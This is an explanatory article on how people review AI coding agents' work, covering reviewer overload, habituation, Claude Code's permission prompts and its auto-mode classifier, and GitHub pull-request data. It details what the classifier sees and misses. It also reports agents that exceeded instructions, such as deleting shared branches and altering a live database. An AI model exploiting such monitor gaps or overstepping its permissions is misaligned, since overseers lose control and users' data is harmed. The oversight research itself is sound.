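# Human review of AI agents' work under heavy load, and the approval of changes nobody has read

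## Why human review falls behind AI agents

In human review of AI agents' work, a person examines and approves what an AI system has produced, or is about to do, before it takes effect. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a command line, with little human input. Software companies use agents to write and repair code, and many rely on a person's approval as the main safeguard against the agents' mistakes. This safeguard works only if the person has time to examine the work. Osmani, a software engineer who maintains popular public projects, observes in the essay *Agentic Code Review* (2026) that until recently a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior one could write it, so review kept pace without anyone planning for it. An agent can now write a thousand lines of code in less time than a person needs to read a paragraph.

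Programmers who work together keep their code in a shared codebase. To change it, a programmer or an agent works on a separate copy and then opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge the change (make it part of the shared codebase). Others can comment on the proposal before anyone accepts it. *About pull requests*, from the manual of the widely used code-hosting site GitHub, lists what a reviewer finds there: a description and discussion, the results of automated tests, and the diff, which is the lines the change adds or removes.

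A merge gate is the set of conditions that a change must meet before anyone can merge it. According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, a project can require a certain number of approvals, passing tests, and approval from the owner of the affected code. It can also cancel an approval if the diff changes afterwards, or require approval from someone other than the last person to modify the change. By default, these rules do not apply to the project's administrators. None of the rules depends on whether the approver read the diff, so a careless approval still counts.

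Agents also pause during their work to ask a person to approve single actions, such as running a command. These requests are called permission prompts, and each covers one step, whereas a pull request may cover hours of work. Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, part of the manual for its coding agent Claude Code, describes which actions trigger a prompt. In the standard mode, the agent may read files freely but has to ask before it edits a file or runs most commands. The user can approve the action once or choose "Yes, don't ask again", which lasts until the end of the session for file edits and permanently within that project for a command. Another mode skips nearly all prompts, and Anthropic advises people to use it only in isolated environments where the agent can do no damage.

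Google requires review of almost every code change. An engineer who marks a change "looks good to me" is saying that the code does what its author says and that other people can understand it. An owner of that part of the codebase must also agree that the change belongs there, and someone trained in the programming language must agree that it follows the language's conventions, though one person often fills all three roles. Google values the check on understandability more than the check for errors, because many people will have to read and maintain the code later.

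All this assumes that the author already understands the change. Osmani points out that an agent's reasoning usually disappears once the diff exists, so the reviewer may be the first person to work out why the code is as it is. Reviewers then have more to work out before they can approve a change than they used to, and the review takes longer.

### Reading time and waiting time

A hypothetical team of five engineers has a combined ten hours a day for review and reads 400 lines an hour. Without agents, the team produces 10 changes a day of 200 lines each, which take five hours to review. With agents, it produces 40 changes a day of 300 lines each, which would take 30 hours.

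| | Without agents | With agents |
|---|---|---|
| Changes a day | 10 | 40 |
| Lines a day | 2,000 | 12,000 |
| Review hours needed | 5 | 30 |
| Review hours available | 10 | 10 |

If the engineers divide their ten hours evenly, each change gets 15 minutes, which means reading at 1,200 lines an hour.

In a study at the network company Cisco, reviewers found far fewer defects per thousand lines of code when they went faster or took on more than 200 lines at once, according to an account on CMCrossroads, a website for software developers. The study covered 2,500 reviews by 50 developers, who reviewed every change to a teleconferencing product over ten months ending in 2006. According to the account, a sensible limit is 400 to 500 lines an hour, and above 1,000 the reviewer probably "isn't actually looking at the code at all". Smart Bear, which ran the study, sold the reviewing software that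 Cisco used. The defect counts are also an imperfect measure of review quality, since nobody knew how many defects each change contained, and people may go quickly through code because it is simple.

Kemerer and Paulk (2009) dealt with part of that problem in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* by controlling for the developer's ability and other factors in two sets of 371 and 246 programs. Review speed still mattered. At 200 lines an hour or less, individual reviewers found more than half of the defects in code, a low share for such careful reading. The invented team would need 60 hours a day to review at that pace.

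Well before a team runs out of hours, changes begin to wait. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, describes this with two rates. The arrival rate is the number of changes that come in per day, and the service rate is the number the team could review per day if it always had work in hand. Utilisation is the arrival rate divided by the service rate. In the simplest queue, with a single reviewer, changes arriving at random moments and review times that vary at random (technically, an exponential distribution), the average time from a change's arrival to the end of its review is:

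mean time in system = 1 / (service rate − arrival rate)

The team can be modelled as one reviewer who works ten hours a day. Without agents, 10 changes arrive each day and each takes half an hour to read, so the service rate is 20 a day and utilisation is 50%. The mean time from a change's arrival to the end of its review is 1/(20 − 10), or a tenth of a day. That is one hour, half of it waiting. The agents' longer changes take 45 minutes each, which lowers the service rate to 13.3 a day. If 12 such changes arrived each day, the average one would take three quarters of a working day to get through review. If 13 arrived, it would take three working days, four times as long, because the reviewer would have so little spare time to catch up after a busy hour.

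At 40 arrivals a day, utilisation is 300%. The formula no longer applies because the backlog keeps growing, by almost 27 changes a day or more than 130 in a working week. The formula also doesn't account for teams reviewing in parallel or putting urgent changes first. Nor does it account for changes arriving in bunches, which makes waits longer. Agents' changes do arrive this way. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them* says that one developer can start a dozen agent sessions before lunch.

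An overloaded team can let the queue grow, let some changes through unread, or spend less time on each. It may do all three on the same day, often without anyone deciding which. According to Osmani, merging changes unread became normal when reviewers could not keep up. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a book-length guide to running such systems, argues that shallow review becomes the rational response, even for someone who means to be careful, when the consequences of a missed defect feel remote. Colleagues see the queue every day, but a missed defect may not surface until months later, in somebody else's work.

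The alternative is to limit the agents' output to what reviewers have time to review. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that organisations set a maximum load per reviewer for each level of risk. When the load exceeds that maximum, the system has to slow down, pause its less important agents or bring in more reviewers. The invented team could then accept only about 13 of the agents' changes a day, and fewer if it wanted them reviewed promptly. It would lose much of the agents' extra output, which is presumably why teams seldom choose this approach.

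### Faults that get through

Delay is at least easy to see. The harm from hurried review depends on how many faulty items pass, and a short formula gives the expected number:

escaped faults = items × prevalence × (1 − catch rate)

Prevalence is the share of reviewed items that are faulty, and the catch rate is the share of faulty items that the reviewer stops. Suppose 5% of the invented team's changes contain a serious fault that the automated tests miss, and careful reading catches 60% of these faults. Without agents, the team makes 10 changes a day, so 10 × 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.2 faults escape per day, or one per working week. With agents, there are four times as many changes, so even with the full 30 hours of careful reading, 0.8 faults would escape per day, or four per working week.

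With only ten hours, the engineers can read a third of the changes carefully and merge the rest unread. Their catch rate then falls to 20% of all faults. At 40 changes a day and 0.05 faults per change, 1.6 faults escape each day (40 × 0.05 × 0.8), which is eight times as many as before, although output has only quadrupled.

Giving every change 15 minutes would be better than reading only a third of them if reading at 1,200 lines an hour caught more than 20% of the faults, but the Cisco results give little reason to expect that. Choosing well which third to read is more promising. If the engineers could pick out the 13 or so changes that held 80% of the serious faults, they would catch almost one serious fault a day in the same ten hours, and about five a week would get through instead of eight. GitHub suggests being similarly selective within each pull request. In its ten-minute routine,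 the reviewer looks first for weakened tests, then for duplicated code, and then follows the most important path through the change from start to finish. GitHub gives no catch rate for the routine, so its effect on safety is unknown.

The catch rate depends somewhat on prevalence, though the formula treats the two as independent. Experience with airport bag screening and mammograms suggests that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, so reviewers may become less attentive as agents make fewer mistakes.

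Some writers conclude that people should stop reviewing agents' changes. *The End of Code Review* (2026) calls the arrangement in which agents write and people review "a dead end", because human review neither scales nor gives genuine assurance, and other agents can do every job of a reviewer at least as well for less money. The arithmetic supports the claim about scale. The rest of the argument depends on what share of faults each reviewer catches and whether different reviewers miss different faults. Suppose an AI reviewer reads all 40 changes and catches 60% of the faults, so that 0.8 a day escape. Adding the overloaded engineers, who catch 20%, lowers this to 0.64 if their catches are independent of the AI's, but leaves it at 0.8 if they catch only faults the AI has already caught.

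The same reasoning applies to a second AI reviewer. Osmani, who uses AI reviewers heavily and thinks well of them, warns that different models miss some of the same problems, especially if they come from the same family. He also doubts that they can judge whether a change was worth making or notice a requirement that nobody wrote down. A comparison that counts only coding errors would not measure either ability.

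### How many agents one person can supervise

A programmer who runs several agents at once meets the limit in another form. Research on robots has a measure for it called fan-out, the number of machines that one person can effectively operate at the same time. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, build it from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot can go unattended before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time (they prefer "interaction effort", because so much of it is thought) is what the operator must spend to get it going again. Each robot therefore occupies a fraction of the operator's time equal to interaction time divided by the sum of interaction time and neglect time. Fan-out is one divided by that fraction, which simplifies to:

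fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If an agent works alone for 30 minutes and then needs 10 minutes of attention, one person can handle four such agents, a fan-out of 4. While the person deals with one agent, the other three are running.

The formula assumes that the machines are alike and independent, that the operator always knows which one needs help, and that switching between them takes no time. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, tested a close variant with simulated robots. Eight people at a time raced for prize money to search a maze, each with 18 robots available. On average, they kept 1.5 robots active when the robots stopped at every obstacle, and 5.1 when the robots could plan a way round. With fewer obstacles in the maze, the average for the planning robots rose to 9.1. These differences were in the direction the formula predicted, but neglect times measured in advance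 were too high, because people stepped in early when they saw a robot heading for a dead end or did not trust it to cope. Olsen and Wood also suspected that interaction time rises with the number of robots, because the operator has to choose among more of them and recall what each was doing.

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time that a vehicle spends waiting for its operator:

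fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each agent in the example waits ten minutes for attention, fan-out drops from 4 to 2.5. In Cummings and Mitchell's simulation of one person supervising four military drones, including the waits cut the predicted capacity by up to 67%. Most of the loss came from operators who did not realise that a vehicle needed them. They also cite several studies in which performance fell markedly once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. Four agents that each need ten minutes in every forty keep a person busy all the time, so a 70% limit leaves room for two, perhaps three. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) separated how long a robot can run by itself from how long its operator believes it can, and found that the two most common older models overestimate fan-out.

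The robot model fits coding agents poorly because a longer run can leave more to review. A robot that drives for two hours instead of thirty minutes does not necessarily leave its operator more to do, but a coding agent that works four times as long may deliver four times as many lines. If the person reads them all, interaction time grows from 10 minutes to 40, and fan-out stays at 4. More capable agents therefore let one person run more of them only to the extent that the person stops reading everything. It is also harder to tell when a coding agent needs help. The robots in the maze stood still when they got stuck, while an agent that has misunderstood its task can go on to produce code that, in the words of GitHub's guide, "compiles, passes every test, and is wrong".

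### Rubber-stamping and justified trust

Rubber-stamping means approving a change without examining it enough to notice a serious fault, and without another good reason to expect that it is sound or harmless. Plenty of changes are approved unread with such a reason. For example, many similar changes may have caused no trouble, or the change may be quick to undo and covered by tests that would fail if it were wrong. Trusting the change is then justified, as long as someone keeps checking that the reason still holds.

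Osmani describes Kun Chen, a former Meta engineer who works alone, ships around 40 pull requests a day and has largely stopped reviewing code. Chen writes detailed plans before the agents start, and he built an automated gate that checks their work before it merges. Osmani finds this reasonable for someone with no large team and no ten-year-old system to protect, but expects the same habits to cause failures in a company with many users.

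An organisation can also have someone read a random sample of changes carefully and use the result to estimate how many faults the unread ones contain. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how many of the faults in the sample the reader catches. If 5% of changes were faulty, a reader who caught every fault would have about a 5% chance of finding none in 60 random changes, so finding none would be fairly strong evidence that the true share is below 5%. A reader who caught only 60% of faults would have a 16% chance of finding none, so the same result would be much weaker evidence.

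Risk tiering, by contrast, sorts items by likely harm so that the riskier ones get more human attention. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* proposes that automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions and people handle those that are irreversible, novel or high-impact. Osmani would give a configuration change an automated check and a glance, but would require tests, two different AI reviewers, a security check and a human who owns the system for a change to a payment system. The danger is that a harmful change may be sorted into the low tier, where no human reviews it. Still, an organisation that samples or tiers knows which changes nobody read, whereas rubber-stamped changes are recorded as checked by a person.

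That record makes rubber-stamping hard to detect, and the approval rate, the most obvious statistic, is little help. If 99% of 500 items are sound, a perfect reviewer approves 495 of them, only five fewer than someone who approves everything without looking. Someone who rejects one item in a hundred at random would match the perfect reviewer's approval rate but stop only 1% of the faults. A high approval rate is therefore to be expected both when agents do good work and when reviewers don't read it.

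Review speed is more informative, at least at the extremes, since nobody can read 300 lines carefully in twenty seconds. But a long review time is weak evidence of careful review, because a page can sit open while the reviewer does something else. The direct way to measure the catch rate is to plant known faults in the normal stream of work and record whether reviewers notice them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends doing this and also recording approvals per hour, time spent on each item and how often reviewers overrule the system.

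### Habituation, alert fatigue and automation bias

People approve work they have not examined partly because they lack time, but also because of habituation and alert fatigue. Habituation is a weakening response to a signal that comes repeatedly and seldom matters. Psychologists studied it in animals and people long before computers produced warnings, and *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) applies the idea to people who review agents' code. Alert fatigue is declining attention to warnings among people who receive too many of them. The term is most familiar from hospitals, where doctors override most drug-interaction warnings.

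Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when available evidence contradicts it. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term in the 1990s, in research on automated aids in aircraft cockpits. People with such an aid sometimes followed its wrong advice, and sometimes overlooked a problem because the aid didn't flag it. A reviewer makes the second kind of error when they approve a faulty change because the tests passed.

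In research on automation, complacency means too little checking of a machine that usually gets things right. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had people perform a simulated flight task while an automated system monitored the engines. Participants missed more of the system's failures when it had been consistently reliable than when its reliability varied. The effect depended on workload. People whose only task was to monitor the engines caught nearly all the failures. A programmer who supervises several agents while writing something else is closer to the participants who were doing several tasks at once.

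Reducing the load does not fully solve the problem, however. Cummings and Mitchell note that operators lose track of events when they are overloaded, but also when they have too little to do and become bored or complacent. It is less certain how far any of this applies to agents that work for hours, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* acknowledges that nearly all the evidence it uses on human oversight predates such agents.

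## Permission prompts in Claude Code: an experiment with 1,053 testers

Claude Code does much of its work by running commands, which are typed instructions for tasks such as testing a program, installing software or deleting a folder. A typical permission prompt in Anthropic's manual shows a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command itself (`npm test`) and a question asking whether to proceed. The user can answer yes, no or "don't ask again", or switch the session to auto mode, in which a second AI model checks the agent's actions in the user's place.

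Users approved 93% of these prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Anthropic does not explain the rise. It acknowledges that most of the commands were probably safe, but takes the August figure as a sign that many users approve prompts by reflex.

Surveys support that reading. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions this way more often than other developers, so ignorance of the danger is unlikely to be the main cause. In the user study for *Options, Not Clicks*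 (2026), only three of the 16 participants said that they read prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" simply to make prompts go away.

### Why plans get more scrutiny than commands

Claude Code also has a plan mode, in which the agent reads the code and proposes an approach. It normally cannot edit the code until the user agrees. According to Anthropic, users rejected 39% of plans but only 3% of requests for single actions.

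Part of the difference comes from how much information the user gets. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, found that plans and previews of file changes give the most information, and prompts for single commands, often one raw line of text, give the least. A user can compare a plan with what they wanted, but may be able to tell almost nothing about a command's effects from its text. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a routine clean-up command that deletes temporary files in one project and the source code in another. The command's instructions are in a separate file, so even a user who read the prompt carefully would not know what they were approving.

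Plans are also much rarer than command prompts. One plan can cover hours of work, while a developer may face dozens or hundreds of command prompts in a day. Users usually see the plan before the work starts, while they are still thinking about the task, whereas a command prompt often interrupts them while they are doing something else.

But a rejected plan doesn't necessarily mean that the user noticed a danger. The button for refusing a plan reads "No, keep planning", and the user can then tell the agent what to change. Many of the 39% were probably ordinary revisions by people who preferred another approach. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They recommend that tools let users distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. The rejection rate shows that people engage with plans,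 but Anthropic has not reported how often they would notice a dangerous step in one. A sound plan also doesn't guarantee that every later command will follow it.

### Getting rid of the prompts

By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written their own rule to let certain commands run without a prompt. A rule that covers only a project's tests does little harm. However, 5% allowed every command, and another 43% had rules for whole programming languages, such as one that allows anything beginning with "python". Such a rule is nearly as broad as allowing every command, since a Python program can delete files or send data as easily as a typed command can. Anthropic does not make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all users or only of those with rules. If they are shares of all users, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad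 one.

A quarter of interactive sessions started with nearly all prompts switched off, and 62% of users had used that mode or chosen "don't ask again" for a command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of how agents handle files, traced 105 of 290 reported problems partly to the way users reviewed actions. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative; some involved both. Users accepted the risk because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts per session.

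The 97% approval rate covers only the prompts that still appeared, so it leaves all of this out. The share of commands that ran unread must have been higher than careless clicks alone would suggest.

Experienced users replace some of this checking with interruptions. In an earlier Anthropic study of Claude Code, summarised in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let about 20% of sessions run with full automatic approval, compared with more than 40% among users with around 750 sessions behind them. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this to mean that experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Interrupting can save a task that is heading in the wrong direction, but it can't undo a permanent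 deletion.

### One dangerous command per session

To measure how many dangerous commands people stop, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for what they knew only as a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment instead of on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. The command never ran, but the research company recorded whether the tester approved it.

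Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. Auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers blocked 6 that auto mode allowed. The other figures in the table were calculated from these by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
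| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Auto mode alone stopped 89.0% of the commands. If either a tester or auto mode could stop a command, the two together would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. Adding human review to auto mode would have stopped six more commands, but it would have required a prompt for every command in every session.

Testers refused 13.6% of commands overall. If their mistakes had been independent of auto mode's, they would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, but they refused only six. Some commands were presumably harder than others for both people and the model to recognise as dangerous.

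Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Habituation could explain the decline, but so could differences between testers, since those who reach 50 prompts may be people who click fast. Anthropic does not report how the researchers chose when to show the dangerous prompt or how many testers saw it late. Someone who refused prompts at random, at the rate seen in ordinary use, would block 3% of dangerous commands, which is only slightly worse than the 5% testers blocked late in a session.

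### Objections to the experiment

Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, published the result in the announcement that auto mode would become the default. With 1,053 testers, the margin of error on the 13.6% is only about two percentage points either way, so the serious doubts are about how the experiment was set up.

Nothing the testers approved could damage their own work, so they had less reason to read a prompt than a developer whose own database is at risk. But they also knew they were being evaluated, which ought to have made them more careful than usual. It is hard to say which effect was larger. A stronger test would plant harmless imitations of dangerous commands in developers' normal work, with their employers' consent.

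The planted commands were also all clearly dangerous from their text, whereas many real mistakes are less obvious. For example, Anthropic has recorded incidents among its own staff in which one agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work on the same code) from a shared server, and another tried to alter a live database. Whether such a command is a mistake depends on what the user meant and who else relies on the data. A developer may know this, but a tester in an unfamiliar environment would not. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the cases where a person's knowledge should help most. However, people who approve obviously dangerous commands are unlikely to catch subtle ones unless they read much more attentively in their own projects.

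Each tester faced only one dangerous command, so the average could also hide large differences between testers. Perhaps each had about a one-in-seven chance of noticing, or one in seven read every prompt and the others read none. An organisation could look for careful readers and give them the riskiest work, but that would not help if everyone's attention lapsed most of the time.

An experiment by Yan, summarised by Salerno and colleagues, suggests that the problem is not limited to Anthropic's test. Yan had 113 people supervise a simulated day of an agent's actions. Some approved each action, some relied on review by a model, and some wrote rules in advance about which consequences to allow. The rules stopped fewer of the actions that went too far than either other method, and a person had explicitly approved most of those actions as they came up.

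### How auto mode decides

When Anthropic launched auto mode as a preview in March 2026, its *Auto mode for Claude Code* still advised people to use the mode in isolated environments. On August 14, auto mode became the default for new sessions on individual and team plans. It has since become the default on every plan for sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor.

Auto mode uses a classifier, an AI model that allows or blocks actions, but many actions never reach it. According to Anthropic's current manual, Claude Code first applies the user's own rules, except any broad enough to let arbitrary programs run. It then allows read-only actions and edits to files in the project folder, apart from certain protected files. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, mostly commands and actions that use the network.

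The classifier works in two stages, as Anthropic described in March. The first is a quick yes-or-no decision, with instructions to block when in doubt. If the first stage blocks an action, the same model evaluates it again, this time reasoning before it decides. In Anthropic's tests, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the second stage reduced this to 0.4%.

Anthropic gives the classifier the user's messages and the agent's actions. It withholds the agent's explanations, because a persuasive one might lead the classifier to a bad decision, and the contents of files and web pages the agent has read, because these might contain instructions from an attacker. As a result, the classifier sometimes cannot determine whether the agent looked up the name of a job it is trying to cancel or made it up.

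The classifier mainly checks whether the user authorised this particular action. If someone asks the agent to "clean up old branches", the classifier should block a mass deletion on the shared server, because the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. By default, it also blocks the agent from sending sensitive data outside, changing live systems or irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session. It blocks the agent from merging a pull request that no human has approved, but it cannot detect whether the person who approved a request had read it.

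After a block, the agent receives a reason and usually tries a safer route. The user can permit a blocked action, but must name both the action and what makes it dangerous, such as the exact branch it would overwrite. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code returns to permission prompts. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the action.

This fallback depends on the same kind of manual approval that auto mode was meant to replace. Testers in the experiment approved 800 of the 937 commands that auto mode blocked, so an ordinary prompt after each block would have stopped only 137 of them. A prompt that appears only after repeated blocks is less routine, and users may well read it more closely, but Anthropic has published no figures on how they respond.

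### Safe actions blocked and dangerous ones missed

A system that blocked every command would have scored 100% in the experiment and been useless, so judging auto mode also requires the rate at which it blocks safe commands. Anthropic's August article does not give that rate. Anthropic's best figure is the 0.4% from March, which comes from 10,000 real actions in its employees' sessions. At that rate, an agent that took 500 actions a day would have two harmless ones blocked, and would usually only have to try again each time.

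False alarms can still outnumber real ones. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, then out of 10,000 actions, auto mode would block about 40 harmless ones and eight or nine of the ten dangerous ones. A user who had to review all these blocks would find that most were mistaken, and might start approving blocked actions by habit as well. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer accounts that Anthropic published, reports that about 10% of sessions since mid-May included a block at Gusto, which makes software for small businesses. One engineer there said that the blocks he had seen made sense, but the company did not report how many were correct.

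In the March tests, auto mode also missed 17% of real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. That figure comes from 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic wrote at the time that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for people who carefully check every action by hand. The August experiment doesn't contradict this, because it compared auto mode with typical users, few of whom seem to check carefully.

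Independent tests on harder cases produced much worse results. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests that left the limits of the agent's permission unclear, and examined the 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that exceeded the agent's permission, partly because more than a third of all the actions were edits to project files, which never reached the classifier. Among the 160 actions that did reach it, the classifier missed 70% of the unsafe ones and blocked 32% of the safe ones. Ji and colleagues chose unclear cases on purpose and say that their results do not conflict with Anthropic's figures for ordinary use. They tested the April 2026 version, and Anthropic has since given the classifier more information about the project and about where data is going.

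Wu, Chen and colleagues tested auto mode on 102 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the request and the command were identical, but the program that the command ran did damage in one task and was harmless in the other, a problem that better judgement alone cannot fix. Auto mode blocked 3.9% of the harmless tasks, and damage occurred in 62.7% of the harmful ones. Both the agent and the classifier ran on other companies' models, so these figures describe auto mode's design better than the product Anthropic's customers use.

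Their alternative, Caper, runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace and then shows a model what changed. When Caper replaced the classifier inside Claude Code, damage fell to 6.9% and false blocks to 2.0%. Caper cannot undo anything that has left the copy, such as a message to another server, so it cuts off the network during the trial run. Like the classifier, a person who reads only the text of a command does not see what it changes. Showing users the effects might therefore improve their decisions too, although Caper's tests involved no human approvers.

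Outside firms that Anthropic commissioned also tested auto mode against deliberate attacks, and it stopped most of them.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval and auto mode in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged, using only accounts whose owners had agreed to such analysis. A model graded how severe any harm was, from 0 to 10, and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm that scored 7 or above, such as deleting rows from a live database, and that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Anthropic found a gap at every level of severity.

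This comparison avoids the main weakness of the experiment, since the users were doing their own work. But they chose the mode themselves, and their choice may depend on the risk. Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to live systems, which are the changes that can cause severe harm. Manual sessions could therefore contain more serious accidents even if the prompts worked well. There may also be a bias in the other direction, because auto mode sessions run longer without interruption and give the agent more chances to do damage.

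The percentages also refer only to flagged sessions. Suppose each mode had the same number of sessions, 10 of them seriously harmful, and the monitoring flagged 159 sessions in manual mode and 417 in auto mode. The shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, although harm was equally common. Anthropic does not report how many sessions each mode had or what share of them its monitoring flagged, so readers cannot rule this out. The result fits the experiment, but it is much weaker evidence that auto mode reduces harm.

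### What remains for the person

The day after Anthropic's announcement, the programmer and blogger Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepted the main conclusion that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not make them safe. But he pointed out that auto mode still let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation that it protects against attacks. He now intends to look for a practical way to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. Such a restriction works whether or not anyone reads a prompt, though somebody has to set it up and maintain it for each project.

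Some users of auto mode still take back control for particular tasks. An engineer at Gusto told Vorwerck that he checks every action by hand when the agent works on live infrastructure. Another, at the self-driving company Nuro, does the same when the agent comments on colleagues' pull requests in his name. Both engineers have kept the prompts for a few actions whose consequences they understand, and these should be easier to take seriously than hundreds of requests to run tests. Neither company has measured whether its engineers catch more mistakes this way.

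Auto mode leaves most edits to project files unchecked on the grounds that people can review them later in the diff. Anthropic reports that, among business customers, auto mode users complete about 25% more pull requests, though this may be because the most active developers adopted it first. Pull request reviewers therefore receive edits that nobody examined at the prompt, and they have more of them to read.

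## Reviewers of agent pull requests on GitHub: rising approval and fewer comments

On GitHub, anyone can see who commented on a public pull request, who approved it and how long it waited. Much of the research on how people review agents' changes uses one collection of these records, described in *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026). It holds 932,791 pull requests that five coding agents had opened by 1 August 2025. Studies of review mostly use a subset of 33,596 pull requests, because the collection includes comments, reviews and diffs only for these. They come from 2,807 projects that had each been starred by more than 100 GitHub users, a rough measure of popularity.

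OpenAI's Codex opened 65% of the 33,596 pull requests. GitHub's Copilot and Cognition's agent Devin opened about 15% each, and Cursor and Claude Code opened the rest. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) describes different ways of starting these agents. A project's maintainer assigns Copilot an issue (a written description of a bug or a wanted feature), and Copilot opens a pull request by itself. A developer starts Codex, Cursor or Claude Code directly. The records end in July 2025, and coding agents have improved a great deal since then.

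### Most agent pull requests show no human review

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found no recorded review for 61% of the 33,596 agent pull requests. Of the 12,975 with a review, 59% had only AI reviewers, 10% had only human reviewers and 31% had both. A person visibly took part in reviewing 16% of all the pull requests.

People may have read more agent pull requests than these figures suggest, because Duma and colleagues counted comments, so a pull request that someone read and approved without commenting counts as unreviewed. Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, points out that a pull request from Codex, Cursor or Claude Code comes from the GitHub account of whoever started the agent, and that person may already have read the diff. Russo also found that 58% of merged agent pull requests were merged within six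 minutes of being opened. Presumably some developers had checked the work beforehand and others never looked at it, but the public record is the same in both cases.

The 61% also depends heavily on which agents and projects are in the data. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, found review records for 51% of Copilot's pull requests but only 5% of Codex's, which make up most of the collection. Projects differ even more. After Russo controlled for the agent, the size of the change and several project features, differences between projects explained almost four-fifths of the remaining variation in whether a pull request drew any review or comment.

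It is therefore fairer to compare agent and human pull requests in the same projects, which Duma and colleagues also did. The table gives their counts as shares of all pull requests.

| | Agent pull requests | Human pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| No recorded review | 29% | 35% |
| Only AI reviewers | 41% | 35% |
| Both human and AI reviewers | 24% | 14% |
| Only human reviewers | 6% | 17% |

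In these projects, agents' pull requests went unreviewed slightly less often than people's, and a person took part in reviewing about 30% of each. The main difference is that people reviewed agents' pull requests without AI less often. Of the reviewed pull requests, 8% of agents' had only human reviewers, compared with 25% of people's.

About 26% of people's comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a failing test, compared with under 2% on human pull requests. Someone may write such an instruction after reading the code closely, or may just be passing on an error message, so the number of comments is a poor measure of how carefully people reviewed the code.

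Russo's data contain a clearer sign that agents' changes sometimes get less scrutiny. In projects with pull requests from both agents and humans, 9.6% of agents' pull requests were merged within two minutes without any review or comment, compared with 2.9% of humans'. The developer who started the agent may still have read the change first.

### What changed among 400 repeat reviewers

*Habituation at the Gate*, the June 2026 study mentioned earlier, examines 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests. Together they wrote 11,429 reviews, about two-thirds of all the human reviews in the data. In each GitHub review, the reviewer approves the change, requests changes, or only comments.

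The researchers split each person's reviews into an early and a late half. Approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews in the early half to 36.8% in the late half. The median time from a pull request's opening to its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. When the researchers divided the reviews into ten steps by experience, the first and last steps differed more than the two halves did.

| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
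|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Only commented (by subtraction) | 60.9% | 52.0% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

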